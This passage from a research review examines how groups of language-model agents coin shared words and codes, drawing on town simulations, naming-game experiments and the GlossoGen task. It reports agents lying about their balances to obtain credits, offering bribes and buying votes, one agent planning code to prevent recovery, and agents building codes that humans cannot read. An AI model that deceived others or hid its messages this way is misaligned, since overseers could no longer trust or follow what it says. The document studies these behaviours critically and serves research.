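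*Give a 9B model persistent suffering states and leave it alone overnight* describes three agents that ran for 12 hours on a small open-weight model on one developer's own computer. They worked inside a software container, and the write-up mentions no air gap. This run is harder to call unscripted because the scaffold was designed to push the agents. It tracked six kinds of "suffering", such as futility and invisibility, each as a score that rose until the agent's behaviour met certain conditions. The scaffold showed an agent its scores whenever the agent chose a goal. At the maximum score, an agent could only examine itself or contact another agent.

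These rules would produce a burst of messages between distressed agents regardless of the model. The write-up quotes one agent planning to install code that "actively prevents recovery", and the developer argues that this came from the agent's accumulated history, not from the prompt. But the scaffold fed that history back into the prompt, already labelled as suffering. The developer could test the labels' effect by running the same scores under neutral names such as "counter 1".

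The developer is more careful about another observation. Two agents independently named a source of stress "Architectural Fracture Risk", although they shared no message channel. The write-up suggests that copies of one model probably choose similar words in similar situations. This is the most likely explanation, but the agents weren't fully separated. They shared a log, which they rarely read, and each agent's prompt included its opinions of the others.

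The developer was also more involved in the run than its description, "No prompts after setup", suggests. The developer added facts about the computer to the agents' prompt during the project, and one agent then dropped its plans to work on hardware that didn't exist. Agents could also ask the developer to change files they couldn't edit. Both practices are reasonable in an exploratory project, but they mean the final behaviour can't be attributed to the agents alone.

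### A minimal design

A small experiment can avoid most of these problems. For example, such an experiment could test whether a private notebook helps a group of agents keep using a shared name after the name has dropped out of their context windows.

Four copies of one open-weight model run in a closed sandbox for 200 rounds. In each round, the software divides them into two random pairs and shows both members of each pair the same irregular shape, drawn on a grid of filled and empty squares. Each agent writes a one-word label without seeing its partner's. Both then see the two labels and score a point if they match. There are 12 shapes, and every agent can see the last 20 rounds. Six of the shapes disappear after round 100 and return at round 160, when the agents can no longer see any earlier labels for them. The experiment measures how often the four agents give a returning shape the same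 label the first time they see it again, before they see anyone else's new label.

Only the notebook varies between runs. The prompt allows every agent to write up to 150 words of notes. In half of the main runs, the scaffold shows each agent its notes in the next round, and in the other half it discards them. Both groups therefore have the same instructions and the same writing task.

Four controls keep the notebook on, except where the table says otherwise, and use the same sets of shapes.

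| Control | What changes | What frequent agreement would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| No channel | The prompt doesn't mention partners' labels, and agents never see them or their own scores | Copies of the model give the same shape the same name anyway |
| Empty channel | The prompt says that a partner's label may appear, but the space stays blank and scores stay hidden | Mentioning a partner is enough to make agents choose more obvious names |
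| No memory | Agents see their partner's label after each round, but no notes or earlier rounds | The agents don't need any history to agree |
| Shuffled partners | Each agent plays against recorded labels from a different finished run | Seeing other agents' labels pushes agents towards the same words, even without a shared history |

The no-channel control matters most, because without it "Architectural Fracture Risk" would look like a convention. The empty-channel control addresses a problem seen in the budget experiment, where an uninformative sentence worked as well as an informative one. Before the main runs, the researcher can ask fresh copies to name each shape and drop any shape that nearly all of them give the same name. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert ran a similar check with 2,000 separate prompts and found no strong preference for any of their ten letters.

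Thirty runs of each of the six versions would make 180 runs and 144,000 labels, which is affordable with a small model. A pilot should show whether 30 is enough. Every run lasts 200 rounds, regardless of how the agents perform, and the study ends when each version has 30 complete runs. If the software can't read a reply, the agent gets one retry before the reply counts as a mismatch, so formatting failures show up as a lower score rather than as missing runs. Nobody writes to the agents. The operator may stop a run only if the sandbox fails, and then discards it, records the reason and starts a replacement with new shapes. The researcher writes all of this down before the first run.

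If agents that get their notes back agree on names for the returning shapes much more often than agents whose notes the scaffold discards, and agreement stays low in the four controls, the notebook has probably preserved names that the group settled on together.

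## What have long open-ended runs found?

The simplest open-ended run has two copies of one model talk to each other with no task. Anthropic tried this with its model Claude Opus 4 and published the results in May 2025 in the model's system card, a report on how the model behaves and what risks it poses. Researchers gave the copies very open prompts, for example that they had complete freedom. In 90 to 100 per cent of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most were writing about cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or nearly empty messages. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, a state that the conversations tended to fall into wherever they began.

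The pattern was very consistent. The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 of the 30-turn conversations, and on average each conversation used it about 96 times and "dance" about 60 times. Anthropic had also seen the pattern in other Claude models. About 13 per cent of tests that gave the model a specific task or role reached the same state within 50 turns, so the pattern didn't depend entirely on the open prompts. But the scaffold helped to produce the later stages, because when the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns.

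Separate pairs all converged on the same behavior, which is a reason not to call it a shared convention. More likely, both copies in a pair had the same mild inclination, and each similar reply strengthened it. The emoji and empty messages are probably not a private code, since two agents with no task have little to tell each other.

### Season one of Emergence World

The agents in Emergence World had much more to talk about, because they had to earn energy to stay alive and could trade credits, write laws, commit crimes and publish blog posts. Emergence AI, a New York company, built this simulated town, ran it and analysed the results itself. It has released prompts and logs but not the software, so *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) had to build its own version from that material.

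Season one had five towns with ten agents each and lasted 15 days. Every town had the same ten roles, including a scientist, a conflict mediator and a risk researcher. The agents could speak to a neighbour, whisper, address everyone, send messages, or post on billboards and blogs. They had three kinds of memory. The scaffold automatically kept a timestamped record of events, which agents had to search to recall something. Agents also wrote diaries summarising their recent past, and kept a file on each of the others, with labels such as "rival" or "collaborator".

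The rules banned theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. Agents read them in a town constitution, in their prompts and in the descriptions of the relevant tools. Agents could also pass new laws with 70 per cent of the vote. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth mixed all four models.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Public posts | New articles in the constitution |
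|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 249 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 281 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 18 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 360 | 15 |

The crimes are completed punches, thefts and arson attacks. The totals come from the company's web page, where Akkil and colleagues summarise one representative run per town. The breakdown by agent in their paper adds up to only 237 for the mixed town, so the total of 352 is best treated as rough.

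The Grok agents all died within about four days and the GPT-5-mini agents within seven. Agents in this world die only when they run out of energy or when the town votes to remove them, and *Guardrails Between Agents* attributes the deaths in the logs to lack of energy. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes but failed to do what they needed to survive.

Early deaths explain only part of the difference in public writing. The Claude town published about 17 posts a day, the Grok town four to five while it lasted, and the GPT-5-mini town about two. The models therefore also seem to differ in how readily they write, and new expressions have little chance to spread in a town where agents rarely write.

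The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals and voted in favour 98 per cent of the time. They may have agreed because ten copies of one model have similar preferences, much as the two copies in free dialogue drifted in the same direction. But the Gemini agents were also copies of one model and disagreed far more often, so this can't be a general rule.

Akkil and colleagues call the outcome of the Gemini town "shared hallucination". Its agents had long philosophical exchanges and built elaborate stories together, but the stories did not match the recorded state of the town. The agents also set fires and hit one another throughout. Rich conversation is therefore poor evidence that agents are coordinating well.

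A smaller example comes from the mixed town, where the few surviving agents proposed creating a new agent called Lux. The town hall marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared on the list of residents. The survivors still spent several days preparing for Lux's arrival, passing a welcome protocol and publishing a letter telling Lux that its arrival would change everything. Someone who read only their posts could easily have thought Lux was already a resident.

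On day 12 in the same town, an agent called Lovely, running on Claude, published a statistical analysis of 2,110 logged tool calls. Lovely made four predictions with probabilities, to be scored later, and cited four earlier papers written in the town, one of them by Kade, the town's other Claude agent. Akkil and colleagues are interested in this exchange because the two agents had started a small research programme that nobody had assigned. They do not rely on Lovely's numbers.

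### Checking what the agents claimed

Agents needed compute credits (CC), and some lied to get them. A lying agent would typically send the message "0 CC, I will shut down, send me 1" to one agent after another while it still had credits. Akkil and colleagues could tell this was false because the software recorded every agent's balance.

The researchers had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read every logged action, including private diaries, and flag possible deception. They then compared each flagged claim with the credit ledger, the voting records and the log of actions.

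| Town | Flagged | Confirmed | Not deception | Impossible to check | Declared experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Mixed | 28 | 12 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini | 16 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers confirmed 39 of the 81 flags. Some of the errors were serious, because the classifier had labeled true reports of thefts and fires as fabricated. The 39 confirmed cases are a minimum, since the researchers checked only what the classifier had flagged.

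The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed deception. Its 11 declared experiments were part of two tests in which agents spread falsehoods to see what would happen. Akkil and colleagues set these aside because it is debatable whether such experiments break the rules.

The records also showed that agents offered far more deals than they completed, so counting the offers in a transcript may overstate how many deals took place. The Grok agents explicitly offered to buy votes about 25 times and offered five bribes. Across all five towns, the researchers could confirm only two bought votes and no completed bribes. One of the two agents paid for a vote publicly rejected the payment and returned it.

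This kind of check works for claims about balances, votes and fires, but much less well for the stories agents tell about their town, which is why half of the Gemini flags could not be checked.

### Did the agents influence one another?

Akkil and colleagues argue that an agent's behaviour depends partly on its neighbours. Their best evidence is that crimes made up 4.6 per cent of the Grok agents' actions in their own town but 0.4 per cent in the mixed town. They describe this as suppression by a more peaceful majority.

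That may be right, but the mixed town had only three Grok agents, and the figures come from one run. The Grok agents there also had fewer violent neighbours to retaliate against, which could have lowered the rate even if no norm spread through conversation.

The evidence for the other direction, that safe agents can learn unsafe behaviour from their peers, is weaker. The company writes on its web page that Claude agents adopted intimidation and theft when they lived with other models. In the paper, the two Claude agents committed only three crimes in 8,168 actions.

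The underlying model doesn't fully explain the crimes either. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 crimes listed in the paper, while Anchor, a third Gemini agent in the same town, committed three.

Crime in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off. According to the company's web page, it levelled off at the same time as seven of the ten agents died. Fewer living agents would be enough to explain the change, but the paper suggests that the behaviour had reached its limit or that the agents had begun to restrain themselves.

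### Season two and its vocabulary

The company released its report on season two on 15 September 2026. In that season, eight towns ran for 16 days, again with ten agents each, more than 120 tools, New York weather and real news. Fernández de Lis (2026), in *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out*, names seven models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Mistral Medium 3.5 and the Chinese models DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max. Each model had its own town, and the eighth town had a mix of models.

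The main finding was that researchers understood less and less of what the agents wrote. Within days, the share of messages they could not follow approached 55 per cent in the Gemini town and 50 per cent in the GPT town, and passed 40 per cent in the Claude town. It reached 20 per cent in the DeepSeek town and stayed below 5 per cent in the Qwen and Mistral towns for nearly the whole run. The Grok town collapsed on the fourth day.

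Andrea Baronchelli, who has studied since the 2000s how groups settle on names, is more cautious. In *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, 2026), he points out that the report is a preprint and that the company ran each town once. The order of the models could therefore change in a second run. He confirms that nobody told the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for it, but he finds no demonstration that they invented a whole language or deliberately hid their conversations.

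Baronchelli also writes that some messages were difficult because they were compressed, some because they relied on metaphors that the group shared, and some because they used technical jargon that did not clearly refer to anything. Other agents may not understand this jargon either, so a town with 50 per cent unreadable messages does not necessarily have a private vocabulary covering half of what its agents write.

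The researchers could not interpret some phrases, such as "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted", even though all the words are human ones. Demurrage, for instance, can mean a charge on money that people hold instead of spending. One guess is that the phrase describes a rule against hoarding that everyone remembers and nobody can ignore.

A single definition can make a strange sentence fairly clear. In *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow*, Downes (2026) quotes an agent running on an Anthropic model: "A paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". Baronchelli explains that agents in one town called independent reviewers "cold hands", so the sentence probably describes a paper that went through three independent reviews and improved after each. The share of messages a reader can't follow therefore depends partly on how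 much of the town's earlier conversation they have seen.

Researchers worked out what several of the agents' expressions meant. The daily rates below are calculated as if ten agents were alive for all 16 days, so they are too low for any town where agents died early.

| Expression | Where it appeared | Local meaning | Uses | Uses per agent per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the ledger remembers | Coined by a Mistral agent | Past actions are on record and will count against you | About 5,000 | 31 |
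| cold read | Mixed town | An independent check that settles a dispute | 1,472 | 9 |
| name-first | Claude town | Taking responsibility for a claim by putting your name to it | 1,065 | 7 |
| clean null | GPT town | A verified absence of a signal, which itself counts as evidence | 863 | 5 |

Downes, summarising an article from Northeastern University, writes that agents used less slang and jargon in a town that mixed different models. This may be because copies of the same model can more easily guess what each other mean. The mixed town still produced the shared expression "cold read", which its agents used more often than the Claude agents used "name-first" or the GPT agents used "clean null".

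### How one phrase became a formula

The history of "the ledger remembers" is the best known. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), a blog post based on the Guardian's reporting, traces it to an agent that added the phrase as a warning to its colleagues after finishing a piece of work. The agents had accounts and reputations, so it was easy to infer that the phrase meant their actions would be recorded and others would look up the record.

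Another agent understood the warning and repeated it. More agents then saw the phrase in use, each time in a situation that helped explain it. Baronchelli describes the same sequence for the season's expressions in general: one agent introduces an expression, others adopt it, and soon they use it without explanation. Leaving out the explanation saves effort but makes the conversation harder for a newcomer to follow.

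By the end, according to SmarterArticles, agents were using the phrase more like a stamp than a sentence. Agents are unlikely to have needed to warn one another 31 times a day each, so many of the uses were probably habit. Fernández de Lis gives the phrase as "ledger remembers who", a fragment that makes sense only to someone who already knows the idea.

The total doesn't show how widely the phrase spread, because 5,000 uses could come from two agents repeating it all day or from ten agents using it occasionally. Agents that keep diaries or search their own records can also pick up a phrase again from their own earlier writing. The number of agents that used the phrase, and the date each first used it, would be better evidence of a shared convention.

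The phrase "the ledger remembers" also shows that a popular coinage need not make messages hard to understand. Any English speaker can understand it at least roughly, and if the agent that coined it lived in the Mistral town, the season's most frequent expression came from one of the two most readable towns. Something else must have made messages in the Gemini and GPT towns hard to read, perhaps many rarer expressions in the same message.

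Famous phrases are also the few that caught on among the many that agents coined. *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (Baronchelli, December 2026; first author Henry Price) tracked newly coined names through about 2.6 million messages from 44,845 agents or accounts. The messages came from eight simulated towns, 40 grid worlds (simple environments made of squares) and a public social network. Agents coined many names in every setting, but few became shared.

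Agents tended to adopt names they had more contact with, and adoption was highest close to the agent that had coined the name. In the towns and on the social network, agents adopted shorter names more often. The names that spread through a town within hours mostly referred to tools and proposals, which several agents need to discuss. These associations fit the account of "the ledger remembers", a short phrase that agents met repeatedly while they worked, but they don't show that shortening a name would make it spread.

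### Documents that outlive their authors

Emergence World's agents can live through the whole run, so a phrase can survive in the memory of the agent that coined it. In *TerraLingua*, a closed sandbox, agents have limited lifespans and new ones take their place. A message is useful only to agents alive to receive it, but a document remains after its author dies, and later agents can read it, change it or write something based on it.

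*TerraLingua* describes branching families of documents, in which later texts build on earlier ones, along with cooperative norms, divided labour and attempts at government. The researchers used a language model as an "AI Anthropologist" to analyse the agents, groups and documents. A model can analyse far more text than a person could read, but it shares some of the agents' linguistic habits and may connect two texts that merely sound alike. The check on deception in Emergence World shows why such analysis needs caution, since it found that just over half of a model's flags were false, unverifiable or debatable.

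The planted scripture in Cognizant's experiment is better evidence that a document can influence agents that never read it. Only eight agents had opened the original, so the religion must have spread to others through what those eight said and wrote.

### What recurred and what happened once

The most repeatable result is how two copies of Claude Opus 4 behave in free dialogue, which Anthropic observed in hundreds of conversations. This result also depends least on agents forming a group convention. Among the towns, the Grok agents collapsed by about the fourth day in both seasons, despite the change from Grok 4.1 Fast to Grok 4.3. The GPT towns were less consistent. The GPT-5-mini agents published almost nothing before they died, while the GPT-5.5 agents of season two used so much unusual language that researchers could not follow half of it.

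Coining names seems to be common among groups of agents that work together long enough. In follow-up experiments, Baronchelli also found that agents invented labels for objects with no distinguishing features, and that separate populations settled on different labels. This is much better evidence of arbitrary conventions than a striking phrase from a single town.

The best-documented expressions of season two ("the ledger remembers", "cold read", "name-first" and "clean null") also share a theme of checking claims and holding somebody responsible. Similarly, the Claude agents in season one passed laws on accountability for wagers and on standards for testing claims. The agents on OpenAI's message board used terms such as "owner" and "VETO", and some began to sign messages cryptographically after others impersonated them.

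Such words are useful to agents that depend on one another's work, but the agents' assigned roles may also explain them. The season-one towns included scientists, behaviour analysts and risk researchers, so the prompts had already supplied a vocabulary of evidence and verification. If season two kept those roles, they may explain much of the use of "clean null". A town of farmers and shopkeepers running on the same models would be a useful comparison.

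Other episodes happened only once, and nobody has shown that another Mistral town would coin "the ledger remembers", or that another mixed town would prepare for a resident that did not exist. In season one, an agent named Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal and described this in its diary as the only remaining act that preserved "coherence". This was one vote by one agent, although the company presents it as a milestone, and the model may have learned the diary's dramatic style from fiction.

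Agents in one of the eight towns Baronchelli studied tried to write outside their simulation, and a burst of new names followed. A new shared project may have created many things that needed names, which would fit the rapid spread of names for tools and proposals elsewhere. Researchers could test this by giving several identical towns a new project on the same day and leaving others without one.

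## What makes agents settle on shared words and codes?

Rerunning a 16-day town simulation with one thing changed is expensive, so most of the evidence about why agents settle on the same word comes from much smaller games. The most studied is the naming game, which researchers ran first with simple simulated agents, then with people, and more recently with language models.

### The naming game

The naming game tests whether a group can agree on a name for something when it has no leader and none of its members can see what the whole group is doing. Andrea Baronchelli and four colleagues published a minimal version in 2006. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, give its rules. Every agent has a list of names, which starts empty, and the software repeats these steps:

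1. It picks two agents at random and makes one the speaker and the other the hearer.
2. The speaker sends a name picked at random from its list. If the list is empty, it invents a name.
3. If the hearer has that name on its list, the exchange succeeds and both agents delete all their other names.
4. If the hearer doesn't have the name, the exchange fails and the hearer adds it to its list.

Suppose four agents need a name for the same object. One possible game goes like this:

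| Step | Speaker and hearer | Name sent | Result | A's list | B's list | C's list | D's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to B | blip (new) | Failure | blip | blip | empty | empty |
| 2 | C to D | zog (new) | Failure | blip | blip | zog | zog |
| 3 | B to C | blip | Failure | blip | blip | zog, blip | zog |
| 4 | C to D | blip | Failure | blip | blip | zog, blip | zog, blip |
| 5 | A to C | blip | Success | blip | blip | blip | zog, blip |
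| 6 | D to B | blip | Success | blip | blip | blip | blip |

Chance plays a large part. In step 4, C had two names to pick from. If it had sent "zog", D would have recognised it, both would have deleted "blip", and the group would have been back to two against two. None of the rules refers to agreement across the group, but once a name has a lead, it is more likely to win, because more agents can send and recognise it and every success deletes its rivals. Calculated over all the possible random choices, the chance that "blip" will win rises from 50 per cent after step 2 to 69 per cent after step 3, 87 per cent after step 4 and 97 per cent after step 5.

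Larger groups go through three phases under the same rules: agents invent many names, the names spread and the agents' lists of them grow, and then one name takes over. Baronchelli recalls that in the 2006 model, the last change was sharper in larger populations.

In 2015, Andrea Baronchelli and Damon Centola tried the naming game on people. They paired participants, showed both the same face and paid them if they gave it the same name. Participants saw their partner's choice but nothing about the rest of the group. When the pairs mixed freely, one name spread until everyone used it. When people could meet only certain others, different names could survive in different parts of the group.

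Agents can also work out what words refer to while they communicate. *没有人类教授语言，没有预设交流规则，AI智能体可自发形成一套词汇体系* (张, 2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a Belgian study of agents that started without a vocabulary. After each exchange between two of them, the agents could invent words, adjust the concept behind a word, or correct themselves if communication had failed. They developed shared vocabularies on 37 datasets, including measurements of wine, data on planets outside the solar system, and pictures of birds and faces. Each word was linked to a typical example in the underlying data, so people could work out what it meant. A vocabulary that agents invent can therefore be readable to outsiders if they can see what the agents were looking at.

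### Language models play the game

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) adapted the game to language models. Its agents had no tools and could only choose a letter, though most of the models ran on outside servers.

In the standard set-up, the software repeatedly paired two of 24 agents, all copies of one model. Each agent chose a letter from the same list of ten, which the software shuffled each time. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Two agents guessing at random would match one time in ten and each lose an average of 35 points per game. They would have to match a third of the time to break even.

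Each agent's prompt listed its last five games, with both players' choices and the points won or lost, but no rule deleted losing names. The prompt instructed the agent to maximise its own points and didn't mention a group, so as far as each agent could tell, it had one co-player.

All the groups reached agreement. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two versions of Llama 3, all old models now, did so by population round 15. In the follow-up study, Flint and colleagues define a population round as one pairing per agent in the group, so each agent plays twice on average. If the earlier study used the same definition, agreement took about 30 games per agent. Llama 2 was slower. Several letters were about equally popular for a while, and then one quickly took over. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement in about as many population rounds. Groups choosing from all 26 letters reached agreement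 too.

In the version with 26 letters, groups kept agreeing on "A", but single agents with no history also overwhelmingly picked it. The agents would therefore have matched most of the time without learning anything from one another, and a researcher could easily have mistaken this for a convention they had developed together. The main experiments used a list without "A" for this reason.

### A preference that appears only in groups

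Even without "A", groups settled on some letters much more often than others. With the list of ten, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 agents favoured particular letters even though the agents' first choices showed no statistically significant preference.

To find out why, Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the list to two letters, Q and M, and tracked Llama 3.1's choices over its first three games. In 10,000 first choices, the model picked M 50.8 per cent of the time, a split consistent with chance. After one game, it nearly always kept a letter that had matched and switched from one that hadn't. It did this for both letters alike, so the overall split stayed even.

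The model first treated the two letters differently in the third game. An agent that had played Q against M, then switched to M and met Q, went back to Q 45 per cent of the time, while an agent with the opposite history went back to M 85 per cent of the time. Averaged over the eight likeliest histories, the model chose M 56.3 per cent of the time. The difference was small, but agents then met M more often, matched on it more often and kept it, until they agreed on M.

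The paper describes this as a collective bias that can emerge without individual bias. That is correct if individual bias means a preference in an agent's first choice, which is what the researchers tested. But the uneven reaction to past games is a property of the individual model, and can be measured by showing one agent a made-up history. The group adds the histories that bring out this unevenness, and enough repetition to turn 56 per cent into full agreement.

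The researchers then tested how firmly groups held on to an agreed letter. They started with a group whose members remembered nothing but that letter, and added agents that always chose the other one. The share of these agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the group already used. In experiments with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent.

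The lowest figure comes from groups of 48, where it amounts to a single stubborn agent. The agents in those groups also remembered only three games instead of five, which may have made them easier to convert. Some Llama 3.1 groups that started out agreed on the less favoured letter drifted to the other one without any stubborn agents. For most models, a minority counted as large enough only if it converted the group within 30 population rounds, so a smaller one might have succeeded with more time.

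### Group size

Testing thousands of agents with a language model behind each one would be very expensive. In the follow-up, later published in *PNAS*, Flint and colleagues used the fact that an agent with two words and a memory of five games can be in only 1,365 memory states. They recorded the model's probability of choosing each word in every state. They could then simulate a group of any size by looking up the probabilities, and they checked that the results closely matched those from real model calls.

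The researchers tested four models on 11 pairs of words, such as "her" and "his", and found that playing in a group could strengthen a single agent's preference, create one where there had been none, or reverse it. For example, single Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The effect also depended on the model. Even though the agents' first choices were almost the same, groups running on Qwen and Phi-4 settled on "her", while groups running on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his". The researchers picked pairs already known to be sensitive to bias, so these effects are probably less common with ordinary words.

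The winning word is more predictable in larger groups. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended in "African" rose from 63 per cent to 100 per cent as the group grew. A few lucky early matches can decide the outcome for either word in a small group, but luck averages out as groups get larger, and the model's slight preference then determines the result. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents, for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White".

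The researchers also derived an equation for the limit in which the group is infinitely large:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

Here x_k is the fraction of agents in memory state *k*, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state *i* moves to state *k* after playing an agent in state *j*. The first term represents agents leaving state *k*, and the double sum represents agents arriving. The equation is deterministic, so the initial fractions determine where the population ends up.

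Once all agents remember only the same word, they keep using it, whichever of the two words it is. For most combinations of model and word pair, either only agreement on the favoured word recovers from a small disturbance, or agreement on either word does, but a group that starts with empty memories settles on the favoured one. In a few cases, neither agreement is properly stable, which explains why large Llama groups never settled on either "less" or "more".

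These results complicate the rule of thumb that a word that appears in every run probably came from the training text, since a large group can settle on the same word every time even when its members, asked separately, choose evenly between the alternatives. Repeating the experiment with small groups helps to tell the two cases apart, because small groups of such evenly split agents will sometimes settle on the other word.

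### How English became "@D8fB"

The naming game explains how a group can agree on one of several ready-made words. It can't explain why messages become shorter or harder to read, because the words are single letters, all equally short, and agents can't combine them. *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) studied that question with agents that started out writing ordinary English.

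In the main task, SaveVeyru, agents try to treat a Veyru, a cube-shaped alien that emits sounds and colours and has fallen dangerously ill on Earth. One agent plays a stranger who is with the patient but knows nothing about Veyru medicine. Another plays a doctor who knows the medicine but can't see the patient. The stranger has to report the symptoms and the effect of each treatment, and the doctor has to send instructions. If they take too long, the patient gets worse. The agents repeat the task over many rounds, with a "postmortem" stage between rounds where they can discuss what went wrong and agree on conventions.

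The agents worked in a closed sandbox that recorded everything and let researchers replay a run. They moved away from English even though nobody had told them to write in code and they had no reason to hide their messages. *AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026) describes one experiment in which an instruction began as a full English sentence and became "@D8fB" several rounds later. The other agent still understood it and acted on it.

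Five ordinary keyboard characters can form about 7.3 billion different strings, so even a message that short can hold an instruction. It is harder for both agents to agree on what each string means. The languages in GlossoGen were compositional, meaning agents could build new words from existing parts. Suppose "D8" named a treatment and "fB" a dose. A doctor who needed a new dose could keep "D8" and change only the ending, and the other agent would already understand half the message. If every instruction had an unrelated string, the pair would have to agree on each one separately.

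Stengel-Eskin and colleagues identify three conditions as essential for such a language to develop: pressure to communicate efficiently, access to the postmortem, and agents that run on a strong model. Only the most capable current models invented languages. Agents also developed their own language under pressure in a second GlossoGen task, a game called "Spot the Differences", so the effect is not limited to the alien medicine task.

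The postmortem makes these codes quite different from the conventions in the naming game, where players never discuss the names and agreement builds up match by match. In GlossoGen, agents can use the postmortem to agree that a certain string stands for a certain instruction. The code still counts as emergent communication because the researchers did not choose it, but the agents may have designed a good part of it deliberately. If they hold their early postmortems in plain English, the transcripts may also contain a key to the code.

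The code agents settle on could depend on whether the scaffold penalizes message length by the character or by the token. A common English word is often a single token, whereas an unusual string like "@D8fB" usually takes several. Such strings therefore help agents more when the penalty is per character. If it is per token, a few ordinary words with special meanings might work just as well.

In other studies, the software plays a larger part in choosing the code. *When LLMs Develop Languages*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, is about reasoning, where long explanations are slow and expensive to generate. Its agents create compact notations, and the method keeps those that lead to correct answers with fewer tokens. This shows that language models can produce useful shorthand when a method selects for it, but it is much weaker evidence that agents would drift towards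 shorthand without that selection.

*Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models* (2026) has two agents invent "alien words" for pictures of alien creatures. Its prompt recommends reusing an existing word when a new picture is similar to an old one, so a small vocabulary could be a result of the prompt. The agents may still have settled on the particular words through their own exchanges, since the software shows each agent which word the other chose.

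### Passing a language on

A code disappears with its inventors if no one else can use it. Researchers who study human language have long used a method called iterated learning to examine what happens when each generation learns from the one before. One agent learns a language from a limited set of examples and then produces examples for the next agent. This limit is called a bottleneck because no learner hears the whole language.

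Suppose a language has words for nine things, each combining one of three colours with one of three shapes, and a learner hears only five of the words. If the words are unrelated, the learner has to invent the other four, and the originals are lost. If the first syllable gives the colour and the second the shape, a learner who has heard every syllable can work out all nine. Over many generations, words with a regular structure survive this bottleneck and unrelated words mostly don't. According to *Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space* (De Ponte, Gaines-White and colleagues, 2026), the key finding of the method is that this regular structure, called compositionality, can arise simply because learners pass the language on.

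In their own simulations, however, meanings that come up very often can keep irregular words, because almost every learner hears them. English speakers say "went" instead of "goed" for much the same reason. But when the researchers made certain parts of meanings common, rather than whole meanings, the language failed to pass from one generation to the next. Learners reliably picked up the common parts but didn't get what they needed to work out how the parts combine.

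Language models can pass on artificial languages too. When two models learn a language of unrelated words and use it in a referential game, the language gains some structure, and passing it to new models makes it easier to learn. But it can also degenerate, with one word covering several meanings. A language with a single word for everything would be the easiest to learn, but it would be useless. The need to communicate counteracts this loss of distinctions. In SaveVeyru, for example, a doctor who used the same word for every treatment would soon lose the patient.

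In GlossoGen, newcomers learned an existing language from usage alone and took an active role in learning it. Learning a language did not require all the conditions that were essential for inventing one. Weaker models that could not have invented the language learned it once stronger models had invented it. The researchers expect that new languages will be hard to start but will spread and keep changing once they exist. The evidence for learning is direct, but how far a language would spread outside the sandbox also depends on whether newcomers need it there.

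A cheap model that never invents a code in tests may still learn one from a more capable model. If a team includes both, a company can't conclude from tests of the cheap model that the team's messages will stay readable.

### Which of these pressures are known causes?

The strongest evidence is that agents settle on shared words by playing repeated matching games and remembering earlier ones. Agents with no history spread their choices over several letters, but the same agents agree after enough games. A reward for matching may not be necessary. Flint Ashery and colleagues cite experiments in which groups of language models reached consensus without any incentive, although only up to a certain group size. In the naming game with language models, changing the group's size or adding stubborn agents mainly affects which word the group adopts.

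Efficiency is the best-supported cause of unreadable codes. The older neural networks that started without language also used long messages until researchers penalised length. The evidence for the other two conditions comes from GlossoGen alone. "Stronger model" is also a loose description, since strong and weak models differ in size, training and how much text they can take in, and any of these differences might be the cause. The same experiments show that agents don't need a motive for secrecy to develop a code people can't read.

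In open-ended settings, researchers only suspect what causes shared expressions. Baronchelli expects them wherever agents interact repeatedly, remember earlier exchanges and need to coordinate. The agents in Emergence World and on OpenAI's message board probably met all three conditions, so neither case can show which condition was responsible.

Agents often share the same underlying model, and it is also unclear how much this helps them settle on shared words and codes. Both naming-game studies with language models used only groups made up of copies of one model, and Flint Ashery and colleagues leave mixed groups to future work. GlossoGen's mixed groups show that one model can learn a language that another invented, but they do not show whether two different models would have needed more rounds to invent it together.

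## Do agents communicate when nobody tells them to?

The agents in GlossoGen had to exchange messages to save their patient, and the agents in the main naming-game experiments earned points only by matching. Neither set-up can show whether agents would communicate if they could finish their work alone and nobody asked them to talk. To test this, Eichhorn and colleagues compared 13 models from five companies in their closed sandbox, where five copies of one model predict hidden functions and may use a message board.

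### Two predictions

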